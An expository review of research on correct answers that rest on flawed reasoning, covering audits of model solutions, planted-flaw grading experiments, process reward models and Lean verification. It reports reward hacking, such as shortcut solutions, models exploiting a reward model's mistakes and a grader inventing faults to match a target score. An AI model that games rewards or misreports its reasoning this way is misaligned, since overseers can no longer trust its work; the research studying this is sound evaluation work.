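An audit's results depend on how it defines wrong reasoning. Ren and colleagues sorted correct answers into hacks and clean solutions, then ran a checker that looks for false steps. It flagged 53% of the clean solutions, mostly for local slips, which can be harmless in an honest derivation. It passed 15% of the hacks, because a hack such as a flawless numerical search contains no false step.

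Testing different models on the same questions, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, shows the effect of the model. Ren and colleagues used one outside grader to compare successive versions of Claude Opus. The share of flagged solutions fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 20.4% for 4.7, but rose to 35.2% for the newer 4.8.

A problem's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. Strong models rarely took shortcuts on Ren and colleagues' textbook problems, but the small models in Advani's study used flawed reasoning to reach 44% to 63% of their correct answers in school mathematics. Some of that difference must come from Advani's stricter scoring.

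For strong models on hard questions, the audits give broadly similar figures. Yeadon and colleagues found false steps behind 16% of correct answers, the proof markers rejected 8% to 30%, and Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 8% to 24% for the eight most accurate models. A reasonable estimate for any one of these faults is about one correct answer in six, though that may be too high for the newest models in competition mathematics. The share with at least one fault could be larger because the audits count different faults, such as shortcuts without a false step in one and slips in honest derivations in another. None of the counts covers unfaithful reasoning, which a grader can't detect from a valid text alone.

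## Experiments on whether graders notice flaws behind correct answers

An audit can only count the flaws its graders notice. The panel of models that Ren and colleagues used, for example, missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found. One possible reason is that a capable model can work out the answer itself and, when a solution reaches the same answer, may treat its steps as sound. To test this, researchers need solutions with correct answers and known flaws, which they can make by damaging good solutions or collect from real work.

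### Planted flaws

For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took good solutions to school word problems and competition mathematics problems and planted one of four flaws in each without changing the final answer. Their dataset, VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), contains 1,001 flawed cases.

| Flaw | What the researchers did | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question, so the solution uses information it was never given | 258 |
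| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular argument | Had a model write confident prose that assumes the answer | 256 |

Graders saw the question and the solution and gave the solution a mark from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. A mark counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or lower than 3 for a flawed one. The instructions included six marked examples. One example, a solution with its steps out of order, received 1 for "a significant error in reasoning".

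The experiment also used two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers and the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. A grader that marked every solution as flawed would score perfectly on VAIR but fail on the sound solutions. A grader that only checked answers would score perfectly on both control sets but get zero on VAIR.

Nine models and 195 American adults took part. The table gives the percentage each group got right.

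| | Solving the problems | Grading: sound, right answer | Grading: flawed, wrong answer | Grading: flawed, right answer (VAIR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 94.7 or more | 90.5 or more | 97.4 or more | 25.2 to 83.4 |
| People | 80.8 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest VAIR score and Claude Fable 5 the highest. GPT-5 scored 51.6%. The models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving the problems, so haste doesn't explain the low scores. People, by contrast, spent less time grading than solving.

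Gemini 3 Flash had written all the wrong-answer solutions, so the graders might have recognised its style instead of finding the errors. To test this, Sun and colleagues had it write 240 more wrong-answer solutions in the style of the original solutions. Five models still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

The table makes the comparison with people look clearer than it is. People graded only the school-level problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while every model marked down less than 10%, so some of people's success on VAIR may come from harsher marking. If we allow for this by averaging the scores on sound solutions and on VAIR, people get 79%, GPT-5 between 71% and 74%, and Claude Fable 5 between 87% and 90%. By this measure, the best current model was a better grader than these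 people, although it still gave full marks to one flawed solution in six.

### Evidence that the answer sways the grader

Sun and colleagues think the grader models have answer confirmation bias, meaning that they confirm the answer and then overlook or excuse faults in the steps. They looked for this bias in the models' chains of thought and activations.

In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The damaged solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance as 25. DeepSeek-R1 identified that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles, but inferred that the student had used the number "internally" and gave full marks.

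Sun and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to classify the graders' chains of thought. Graders often solved the problem themselves first, and many either missed the flaw or excused it. They excused flaws far less often when the answer was wrong. The classifications are only roughly reliable, since they matched human labels in about three-quarters of the 100 cases checked.

Some of the excuses are also more reasonable than Sun and colleagues allow. In their main example, a student is asked how many of 60 vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. In the circular solution, the student invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that the answer is 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote this equation. But the student did write that 20,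 when doubled for the cars, "completes the set of 60", which is the same check in words, though not a derivation.

Sun and colleagues examined the internal activations of four graders with downloadable weights. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a solution was sound. The training examples were sound solutions that the model had passed and flawed ones that it had rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe reached 89% accuracy on new examples of these two kinds but did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had passed. Sun and colleagues infer that a correct answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of whether the reasoning is valid.

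A simpler explanation for that result is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the solution was sound, since the verdict was correct in every training example. Such a probe would be wrong about every flawed solution that the model passed.

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on data that included these mistaken verdicts, which removes the problem. Its accuracy on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had passed was still close to chance. But the results vary more when separated by kind of flaw. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions of each kind that the verdict and the probe identified for two of the models.

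| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B verdict | GPT-oss-20B probe | Qwen3-235B verdict | Qwen3-235B probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular argument | 93.7 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 | 66.4 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing step | 41.1 | 56.9 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

If both GPT-oss-20B columns cover the same solutions, the probe must have recognised at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model passed. The model's activations therefore contained information about the disorder that its verdicts didn't reflect. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detects the flaw and then excuses it. But the probe may instead have picked up on an odd last step that the model didn't treat as a fault.

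The strongest causal evidence comes from patching, or replacing some of a model's activations with those from another run. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had marked correct and added one to the final answer to make it wrong. They recorded the model's activations for the altered answer, then inserted them while the model graded the original solution. This changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts to "incorrect", depending on the model, even though the steps stayed the same.

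This shows that the answer affects the verdict, but not that a correct answer had hidden the flaw, since a grader that ignored the steps entirely would also change its verdict. In one example, GPT-oss-20B rejected a patched algebra solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, an error the patch had introduced. The model still didn't object to the circular argument. Better evidence would be a grader naming the original flaw when given the patched solution.

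Sun and colleagues also found this weakness in process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 68% of those with right answers, and only 49% of those with a missing step.

### Whether shuffled and omitted steps are fair examples

Some of the flaws in VAIR's solutions are debatable. One shuffled solution starts by adding 22 and 11 hours, but the lines that establish those numbers come later. Every equation is true, and a patient reader can put them in order. GPT-5.4 remarked that the order was "not ideal" and gave full marks. This went against the marking instructions, which treated such disorder as a serious error, but many teachers would consider it only bad presentation.

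Omitted steps are harder to judge because every written argument leaves something out. The cyclist's solution skips one subtraction, 40 − 15, which most readers can supply. People also did little better than chance on missing steps. In their study of physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues told annotators to count an omitted derivation as an error only if it led to a false statement.

An omission matters more if the reader has no independent reason to believe the missing claim. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example from a logic puzzle with made-up rules. After establishing that something was operational and involved dispensers, the model QwQ-32B concluded that it was controlled, but didn't state the rule that connects these facts. A formal logic checker rejected the step, but the model graders accepted it, apparently filling in the rule themselves.

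This dispute affects how much of the VAIR result to believe. Shuffled and missing steps make up 487 of the 1,001 cases, so nearly all of GPT-5's failures could in principle fall among them. But o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of the cases, so it must also have passed at least half of the circular arguments and missing premises. Qwen3-235B caught an average of 87% of these two less disputable flaws but only 44% of the shuffled and missing steps.

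Missing premises are probably the fairest test in VAIR, since the solution relies on a fact that isn't in the question. The open models caught only 63% to 73% of them, so the weakness remains when the disputed cases are excluded.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested a different kind of planted flaw in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They asked ten models to give a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, then asked each model whether its own output fitted that description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.79 when the answer was wrong too. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score could mean either that the model misjudged a wrong explanation or that it failed to write one.

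### Natural mistakes and the effect of an answer key

Yeadon and colleagues tested graders on mistakes that models had made on their own, rather than on planted flaws. In their physics solutions, 24 right answers came with a false step, which is 16% of the right answers and 22% of the 107 flawed solutions. The other 83 flawed solutions had wrong final answers, so a program that checked only final answers would flag all of them (77.6% of the flawed solutions) and raise no false alarms. Yeadon and colleagues measure graders by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed. Guessing scores 0.5, and the answer-checking program would score (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888 while missing all 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

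Eight models graded the solutions, first without the true answer and then with it. The grading instructions warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. The bottom three rows are approximate because they were calculated from the published averages.

| | Without the answer | With the true answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Flagged: wrong answer (83 solutions) | 65% | 95% |
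| Flagged: right answer, false step (24) | 52% | 44% |
| Flagged: right answer, no false step (130) | 35% | 24% |

Giving graders the true answer greatly improved their overall scores, but it didn't help them find errors behind right answers. The drop from 52% to 44% could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −20 to +3 percentage points. Among solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the true answer and 0.597 with it, both only a little better than guessing. Even with the true answer, the average grader did worse overall than the program that only compares answers.

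Individual graders differed widely from these averages. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and only 4% of the clean ones. DeepSeek-v4flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

The 24 errors were also mostly minor. Eight occurred while the model was exploring an approach or were corrected later, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that didn't affect the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One of the two was in a response to a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". That answer is correct, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

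About 16% of the right answers included a false step, but only 2 of 154 (1.3%) rested on an argument that failed. The smaller figure is the better measure of how often these models were merely lucky, though it is very imprecise. A grader that passes a harmless error has not followed its instructions, but it may still have judged correctly whether the argument works.

### Swapping the answer

To isolate the effect of the answer key, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the graders 82 solutions with wrong answers, along with a false key that presented each wrong answer as correct. The flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. Claude Fable 5's rate dropped from 83% without a key to 19% with the false one.

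Some deference to a trusted key is reasonable. Every wrong answer in this dataset came from a solution with a false step, but only 16% of right answers did, so a grader should be less suspicious once it learns that an answer is right. But this can't justify everything the graders did, because the key doesn't change whether an equation is false. In 177 cases, a grader without a key had identified the first false step exactly. It passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true key, but 98 when given the false one.

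The researchers also gave graders a wrong answer key for 50 solutions that the reference labels mark as correct. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the grader made up a fault in a middle step instead of reporting only that the final answer disagreed with the key. The same could happen in ordinary benchmarks, because their answer keys are sometimes wrong.

Graders don't always follow the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models whether answers to factual questions matched a reference, and sometimes replaced the reference with a false one. With false references, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Models often rejected answers that matched the false reference.

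In both experiments, the grader's belief about the right answer interfered with the task, though the results seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when the replacement agreed with what the grader already believed. The grader may rely on its own knowledge instead of the key when a science question is familiar, but it has less knowledge to rely on when the question is very hard physics. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

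### Disagreement about which step is wrong

In a stricter test, the grader must name the faulty step, but people often disagree about which step that is. Physicists and the debating AI models named the same first false step in 51.4% of the physics solutions where both had named one. Random choice would have matched in 15.1%. In an earlier trial with six human annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Their choices were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

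The model graders named the labelled step in 26% of flawed solutions when they did not have the true answer and in 38% when they did. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all agreed, these figures rose to 38% and 63%. Some of the graders' apparent mistakes therefore reflect debatable labels, although the agreed cases probably also contain the clearest errors.

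### Pupils' work and false alarms

Teachers also have to detect correct answers that rest on wrong reasoning. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 responses by pupils to 15 mathematics questions, each with a short written explanation. One pupil solved (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

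Experts had found a misconception behind a correct answer in 343 responses, or 1.6% of the total. Two questions accounted for 71% of these cases, because their numbers happened to let a common mistake produce the right answer. Question writers could prevent many such cases by checking whether known mistakes lead to the right answer before using a question.

On 61 such cases, a small model trained for the task caught 57% and Gemini 3 Flash caught 84%. Gemini also wrongly marked down 6% of pupils whose reasoning was sound. That sounds like a low error rate, but pupils with sound reasoning were far more numerous:

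false alarms per detection = (false-alarm rate × sound cases) / (detection rate × flawed cases)

Imran and Bulathwela report about 4.3 false alarms for each real detection. If an answer key first removes the wrong answers, the published rates give about 2.7: (0.06 × 60) / (0.84 × 1.6). Either way, most of the flagged pupils would be flagged by mistake. If the same grader kept these error rates on the physics solutions with right answers, it would raise only about 0.4 false alarms per detection, because flaws are much more common in those solutions.

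Imran and Bulathwela's follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), tested whether a mark scheme describing the expected method would help. The mark scheme reduced the share of sound responses that the model Gemma 4 wrongly flagged from 25.4% to 18.0%, but did not help it catch more misconceptions. Even with the mark scheme, the model raised about eight false alarms for each misconception it caught.

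Imran and Bulathwela also tested Gemini 3 Flash on model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, in which people had labelled the errors. It detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with right answers. This 10.5-point gap is much smaller than most of the gaps in VAIR. It may even overstate the answer's effect on detection, since errors that leave the answer correct may be milder and harder to spot.

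### Wrong plans with correct steps

The pupil's rule for negative numbers is harder to catch because the subtraction 8 − 5 = 3 and the final answer are both correct. A program that only looked for false equations would find nothing wrong, since the mistake is in the reason for choosing those operations.

Hegde (2026) measured this limit in *Detection Is Not Enough*, using school word problems and a weak model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat. A program checked whether the equations in each solution were true, whether the solution used the numbers in the question, and whether each step followed from earlier values. Of the solutions with wrong answers, 67.1% contained no false equation.

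In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82. Every calculation is correct and every number comes from the question or an earlier step, but the correct answer is $18. The program passed the solution. It flagged 12% of solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, a lower rate than the 18.3% for solutions with right answers.

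These solutions had wrong answers, so an answer key would have caught them. If a wrong plan happens to give the right number, neither the key nor a check of the arithmetic will reveal the error. A grader has to compare the plan with the question. As an alternative, Hegde changed a number in the question and compared the model's new answer with the answer the written plan would give. The two answers differed for 81% of solutions with wrong plans or misread questions, but also for 45.5% of solutions with right answers, partly because the model was so unreliable.

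### What a fair test of a grader needs

A fair test should show graders the same flawed steps with a right answer and with a wrong one. Otherwise, graders may catch fewer flaws behind right answers only because those flaws are milder. Changing the answer adds a new error, as it did in the patching experiment, so a grader should get credit only if it describes the original flaw. Requiring the exact step number is too strict, since experts agree on it only about half the time.

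The flaws should include both false statements and wrong plans carried out with correct arithmetic. At least two experts should agree that each flaw undermines the argument. Researchers can also include shuffled or omitted steps, but they must score these separately and tell graders how much a solution may leave out. They should use natural errors as well as planted ones, because success on planted flaws may not carry over to real work. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which used solutions written by students, no model grader exactly matched the experts' mark more than 38% of the time.

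Graders should work without an answer key, at least at first. Repeating the test with a correct key and then an incorrect one would show how much they rely on the key. Researchers should report results for flawed solutions with right answers separately, next to the false-alarm rate on sound solutions, and use both to calculate false alarms per detection at the rate of flaws expected in practice. People should grade the same items under the same instructions.

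The test must also include enough flawed solutions. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 among 237 solutions to very hard questions. If a grader caught half of those 24, its detection rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 flawed solutions.

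## Supervising and checking each step

Most of the graders described so far are general-purpose models that researchers asked to mark a solution. Developers also use process reward models, which score each step, to choose between solutions or to train other models, an approach they call process supervision. Whether a process reward model catches bad steps behind right answers depends largely on where its training labels come from.

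### Outcome rewards and process rewards

Suppose a box holds 12 eggs. Maria buys four boxes, breaks six eggs and shares the rest equally among three people. A model works out each person's share:

1. Four boxes hold 4 × 12 = 48 eggs.
2. After six break, 48 − 6 = 44 eggs remain.
3. Sharing 42 eggs among three people gives 14 each.

The answer, 14, is correct. Step 2 is false, because 42 eggs remain, and step 3 uses the right number without explaining the change.

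With an outcome reward, a program compares 14 with the answer key and gives the solution 1 point. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the whole solution, including step 2. With a process reward, a person or a process reward model scores every step. Suppose the reward model gives steps 1, 2 and 3 a 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60 chance of being correct.

Developers have to combine these scores to rank whole solutions. The product is 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, and the minimum is 0.10, so both methods give the solution a low score. The average is 0.56, which partly hides the false step. The product also tends to fall as solutions get longer, even when every step is sound. Twenty sound steps that score 0.95 each have a product of only 0.36, but their minimum is still 0.95. However, the minimum does not show whether a solution has one doubtful step or five.

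### Two early experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems. They had people check how many solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses 6 a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

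The paper's best-known result is that, among solutions with correct answers, the share containing reasoning errors fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% came from earlier work with a different model, so comparisons between the paper's own models are more informative. Each of these models wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
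| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then rewards from the model trained on answers | The same reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then rewards from the model trained on steps | The same reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

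The first two models got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained on answers alone made many more reasoning errors. The 3.4% result came from a model that first imitated human solutions and then learned from a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, so it did not depend on human labels for individual steps.

That reward model's predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model could recognise a sound step more easily than it could work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps may lead to good outcomes more often in other fields.

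The error rates are imprecise because the researchers checked 200 solutions with correct answers per model, so 3.4% is about seven solutions. That rate also depends on how many raters had to object to a step. It is 0% if both had to object and 6.8% if one was enough. The differences among the last four rows are therefore too small to interpret, but the gap between them and the first row is probably real.

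In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI extended process supervision to harder problems. They released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. Using a process reward model to select among many attempts, their system reached the correct final answer on 78.2% of a representative subset of 500 problems. This is good evidence that step labels help to find right answers, but only Uesato and colleagues measured how often right answers came with wrong steps.

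### Labelling steps without people

Human labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can follow. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with an automatic method that needs only the answer key. A model starts from a given step and finishes the solution eight times. The step's score is either the share of these continuations that reach the right answer (a soft label) or "good" if at least one does (a hard label).

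In the egg problem, six of the eight continuations from the false step "48 − 6 = 44" might go back to the question, subtract 6 from 48 again, get 42 and answer 14. The other two might divide 44 by 3 and get the answer wrong. The false step would then have a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of "good", because later steps can repair it. If seven of eight continuations from the true first step succeed, its soft label is 0.88, only slightly higher.

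With hard labels, even an occasional repair is enough. If a continuation has probability *r* of repairing the error, the false step counts as good with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)⁸

This is 57% if *r* is 0.1 and 90% if *r* is 0.25. Running more continuations makes the mistake more likely. A correct step in a hard problem that the model solves only one time in ten also has a 57% chance of counting as good. The method can't distinguish the two steps because it still judges each step only by the chance of reaching the right answer.

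*Math-Shepherd* deliberately rates a step by how likely it is to lead to the right answer, and acknowledges that this makes the labels noisy. Training with its process reward model still raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, and using the reward model to choose among 256 attempts raised it further to 43.5%. The paper doesn't report how many of the correct answers had sound steps.

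### A benchmark of located errors

To test whether models can find wrong steps themselves, researchers need solutions in which experts have already marked those steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half had correct final answers. Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more annotators, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions this way.

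Among solutions with right answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The rate clearly rises with difficulty, but the solutions came from 2024 models, some with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the percentages don't describe current models. The experts also counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, whereas Yeadon and colleagues counted an omission only if it led to a false statement. This probably explains part of the difference from their 16%.

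*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, found that answers and reasoning hardly ever differed in correctness on a 500-problem subset of MATH. It argues that invalid reasoning is unlikely to reach a correct answer when so many answers are possible. But the only judge of the reasoning was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the reference solution. Graders with an answer key often overlook errors in reasoning that reaches the right answer, so this result may understate the problem.

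ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a flawed solution and report no error in a sound one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's success rates on flawed and sound solutions. The *Math-Shepherd* reward model succeeded on 14% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 73% of sound ones, for an F1 of 24, and its average F1 over the benchmark's four problem sets was 31.5. A process reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 56.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not specifically trained to grade solutions, averaged 87.9.

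### How process models drifted back to the answer

Alibaba's Qwen team, which built ProcessBench, then examined why process reward models did so badly on it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on labels from three sources and tested each version in two ways. In the "best of eight" test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions, and only its final answer counts.

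| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-eight accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The accuracy differences are small, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three sources. The differences in finding errors are much larger. The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions.

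The best-of-eight test puts strict process reward models at a disadvantage, because a model that rejects a right answer over a false step may select a wrong one instead, while a tolerant model keeps the right answer and is marked correct. Developers who tune their models for this test therefore favour tolerance. In four of the publicly available models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score largely determines a solution's overall score, whether step scores are combined by taking the minimum or the product, so these models were often judging the answer rather than the steps before it.

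Step scores should also be combined differently when the model is trained on labels from continuations. Each score predicts the final result, so multiplying the scores counts much the same prediction several times. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for these models, while using the product or minimum worked better for models trained on judgements of the steps themselves.

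To fix this, the team kept a training solution only if the continuations and a judging model located the error in the same place. They trained two new process reward models on the roughly 40% of the data that remained. Across the pooled set of 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the *Math-Shepherd* model located 14% of the errors, the PRM800K model 33%, and the new models 56% and 66%.

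A right answer didn't always make errors harder for the new models to find. On Omni-MATH, the smaller model found 56% of errors behind right answers and 55% of those behind wrong ones (calculated from the published rates). On OlympiadBench, it found 48% and 58%, respectively. Right answers made errors harder to find by a larger margin on VAIR, where process reward models fail in much the same way as other graders.

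Part of the remaining weakness comes from the training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models often give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible. Even a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error, so the training data contains far more correct steps than incorrect ones.

### Graders that do more work

A process reward model usually gives scores without writing any reasoning. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested whether a general model that reasons before each verdict would do better. QwQ-32B scored 74.5 on ProcessBench when it read each solution once, below the 78.3 of the best of the trained process reward models. Reading the whole solution eight times and taking a vote raised its score to 76.8. Checking each step separately took about as much compute,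 since solutions averaged between seven and eight steps, and raised the score to 79.3. Doing both gave 82.0.

Developers have trained graders to judge whole proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a grader to list the faults it found and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between the two scores.

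This reward had the same weakness as an outcome reward, because a grader could earn it by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The DeepSeek researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. With its feedback, the average quality of the first grader's reports, as judged by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of its proof scores did not change.

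The researchers then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. On the hardest problems, that model kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a limit. If every check had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 would miss it in about one of every 850 flawed proofs. But checks by the same model can miss the same flaws, so the real protection is weaker.

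Human experts marked the final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results are stronger evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, because DeepSeek's own grader graded the proofs in that comparison.

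*VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to exploit its mistakes without reasoning any better. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the final evaluation is circular if it uses the same family of graders as training.

Trained graders have since become part of benchmarks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses one, trained on expert annotations, to mark proofs of 245 university-level problems. Any systematic error in such a grader affects the published scores. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for such weaknesses using a system that repeatedly criticises and revises flawed proofs to make their flaws harder to detect.

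*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote made an accepted proof more likely to be valid, but passed fewer valid proofs than a majority vote did. An evaluator worried about correct answers that rest on wrong reasoning would usually prefer unanimity.

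### Checking steps with a program

A program can check some steps without a grader's judgement. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generated engineering problems from 150 templates and used a program to recalculate the arithmetic shown in models' solutions. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored about 99% on final answers, but the program flagged a calculation in 14.3% of Claude's correct answers and 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude also showed more calculations, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. An expert was able to decide 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 of them.

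The program can't check whether a model chose the right formula. Gull and colleagues planted a misstated rule in 60 solutions with correct answers, and the program flagged none of them. Each of four model judges caught at most about a third of them. Together, the arithmetic check and a model judge found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

In mathematics, a proof written in Lean removes this gap. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms (its basic assumptions) or from results already proved. A proof that uses a misstated rule fails because the rule itself needs a proof. This is the strictest form of process supervision, because the kernel verifies each step instead of estimating whether it is valid.

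The largest recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, which includes 175,187 files of Lean code. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for certifying it:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.
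- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Someone could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by listing the axioms the main theorems depend on and finding only Lean's three standard ones. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result and also ran a second, independently written kernel on the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems need. None of these checks required knowing how Claude found the proof.

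The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines this problem in the release's related theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta. In two of these statements, a strict inequality excludes zeros on the edge of the region. Without it, the statements would be false and therefore unprovable. Excluding too many points would be a more dangerous error, because the weaker theorem would be easier to prove and Lean would still accept it.

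Most model solutions are in ordinary language, so researchers are looking for ways to check them with Lean. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 ordinary-language proofs and trained graders on the labels. These graders beat ones trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks. Some of the gain may have come from training on proofs rather than from the better labels. The errors in the training proofs all came from Claude, so the graders may miss other kinds of errors.

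*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks people's proofs by translating them into Lean. It rarely passed a wrong or incomplete proof, but it marked 15 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong or incomplete. Lean's kernel doesn't reject valid Lean proofs, so these errors probably arose in the translation from ordinary language.
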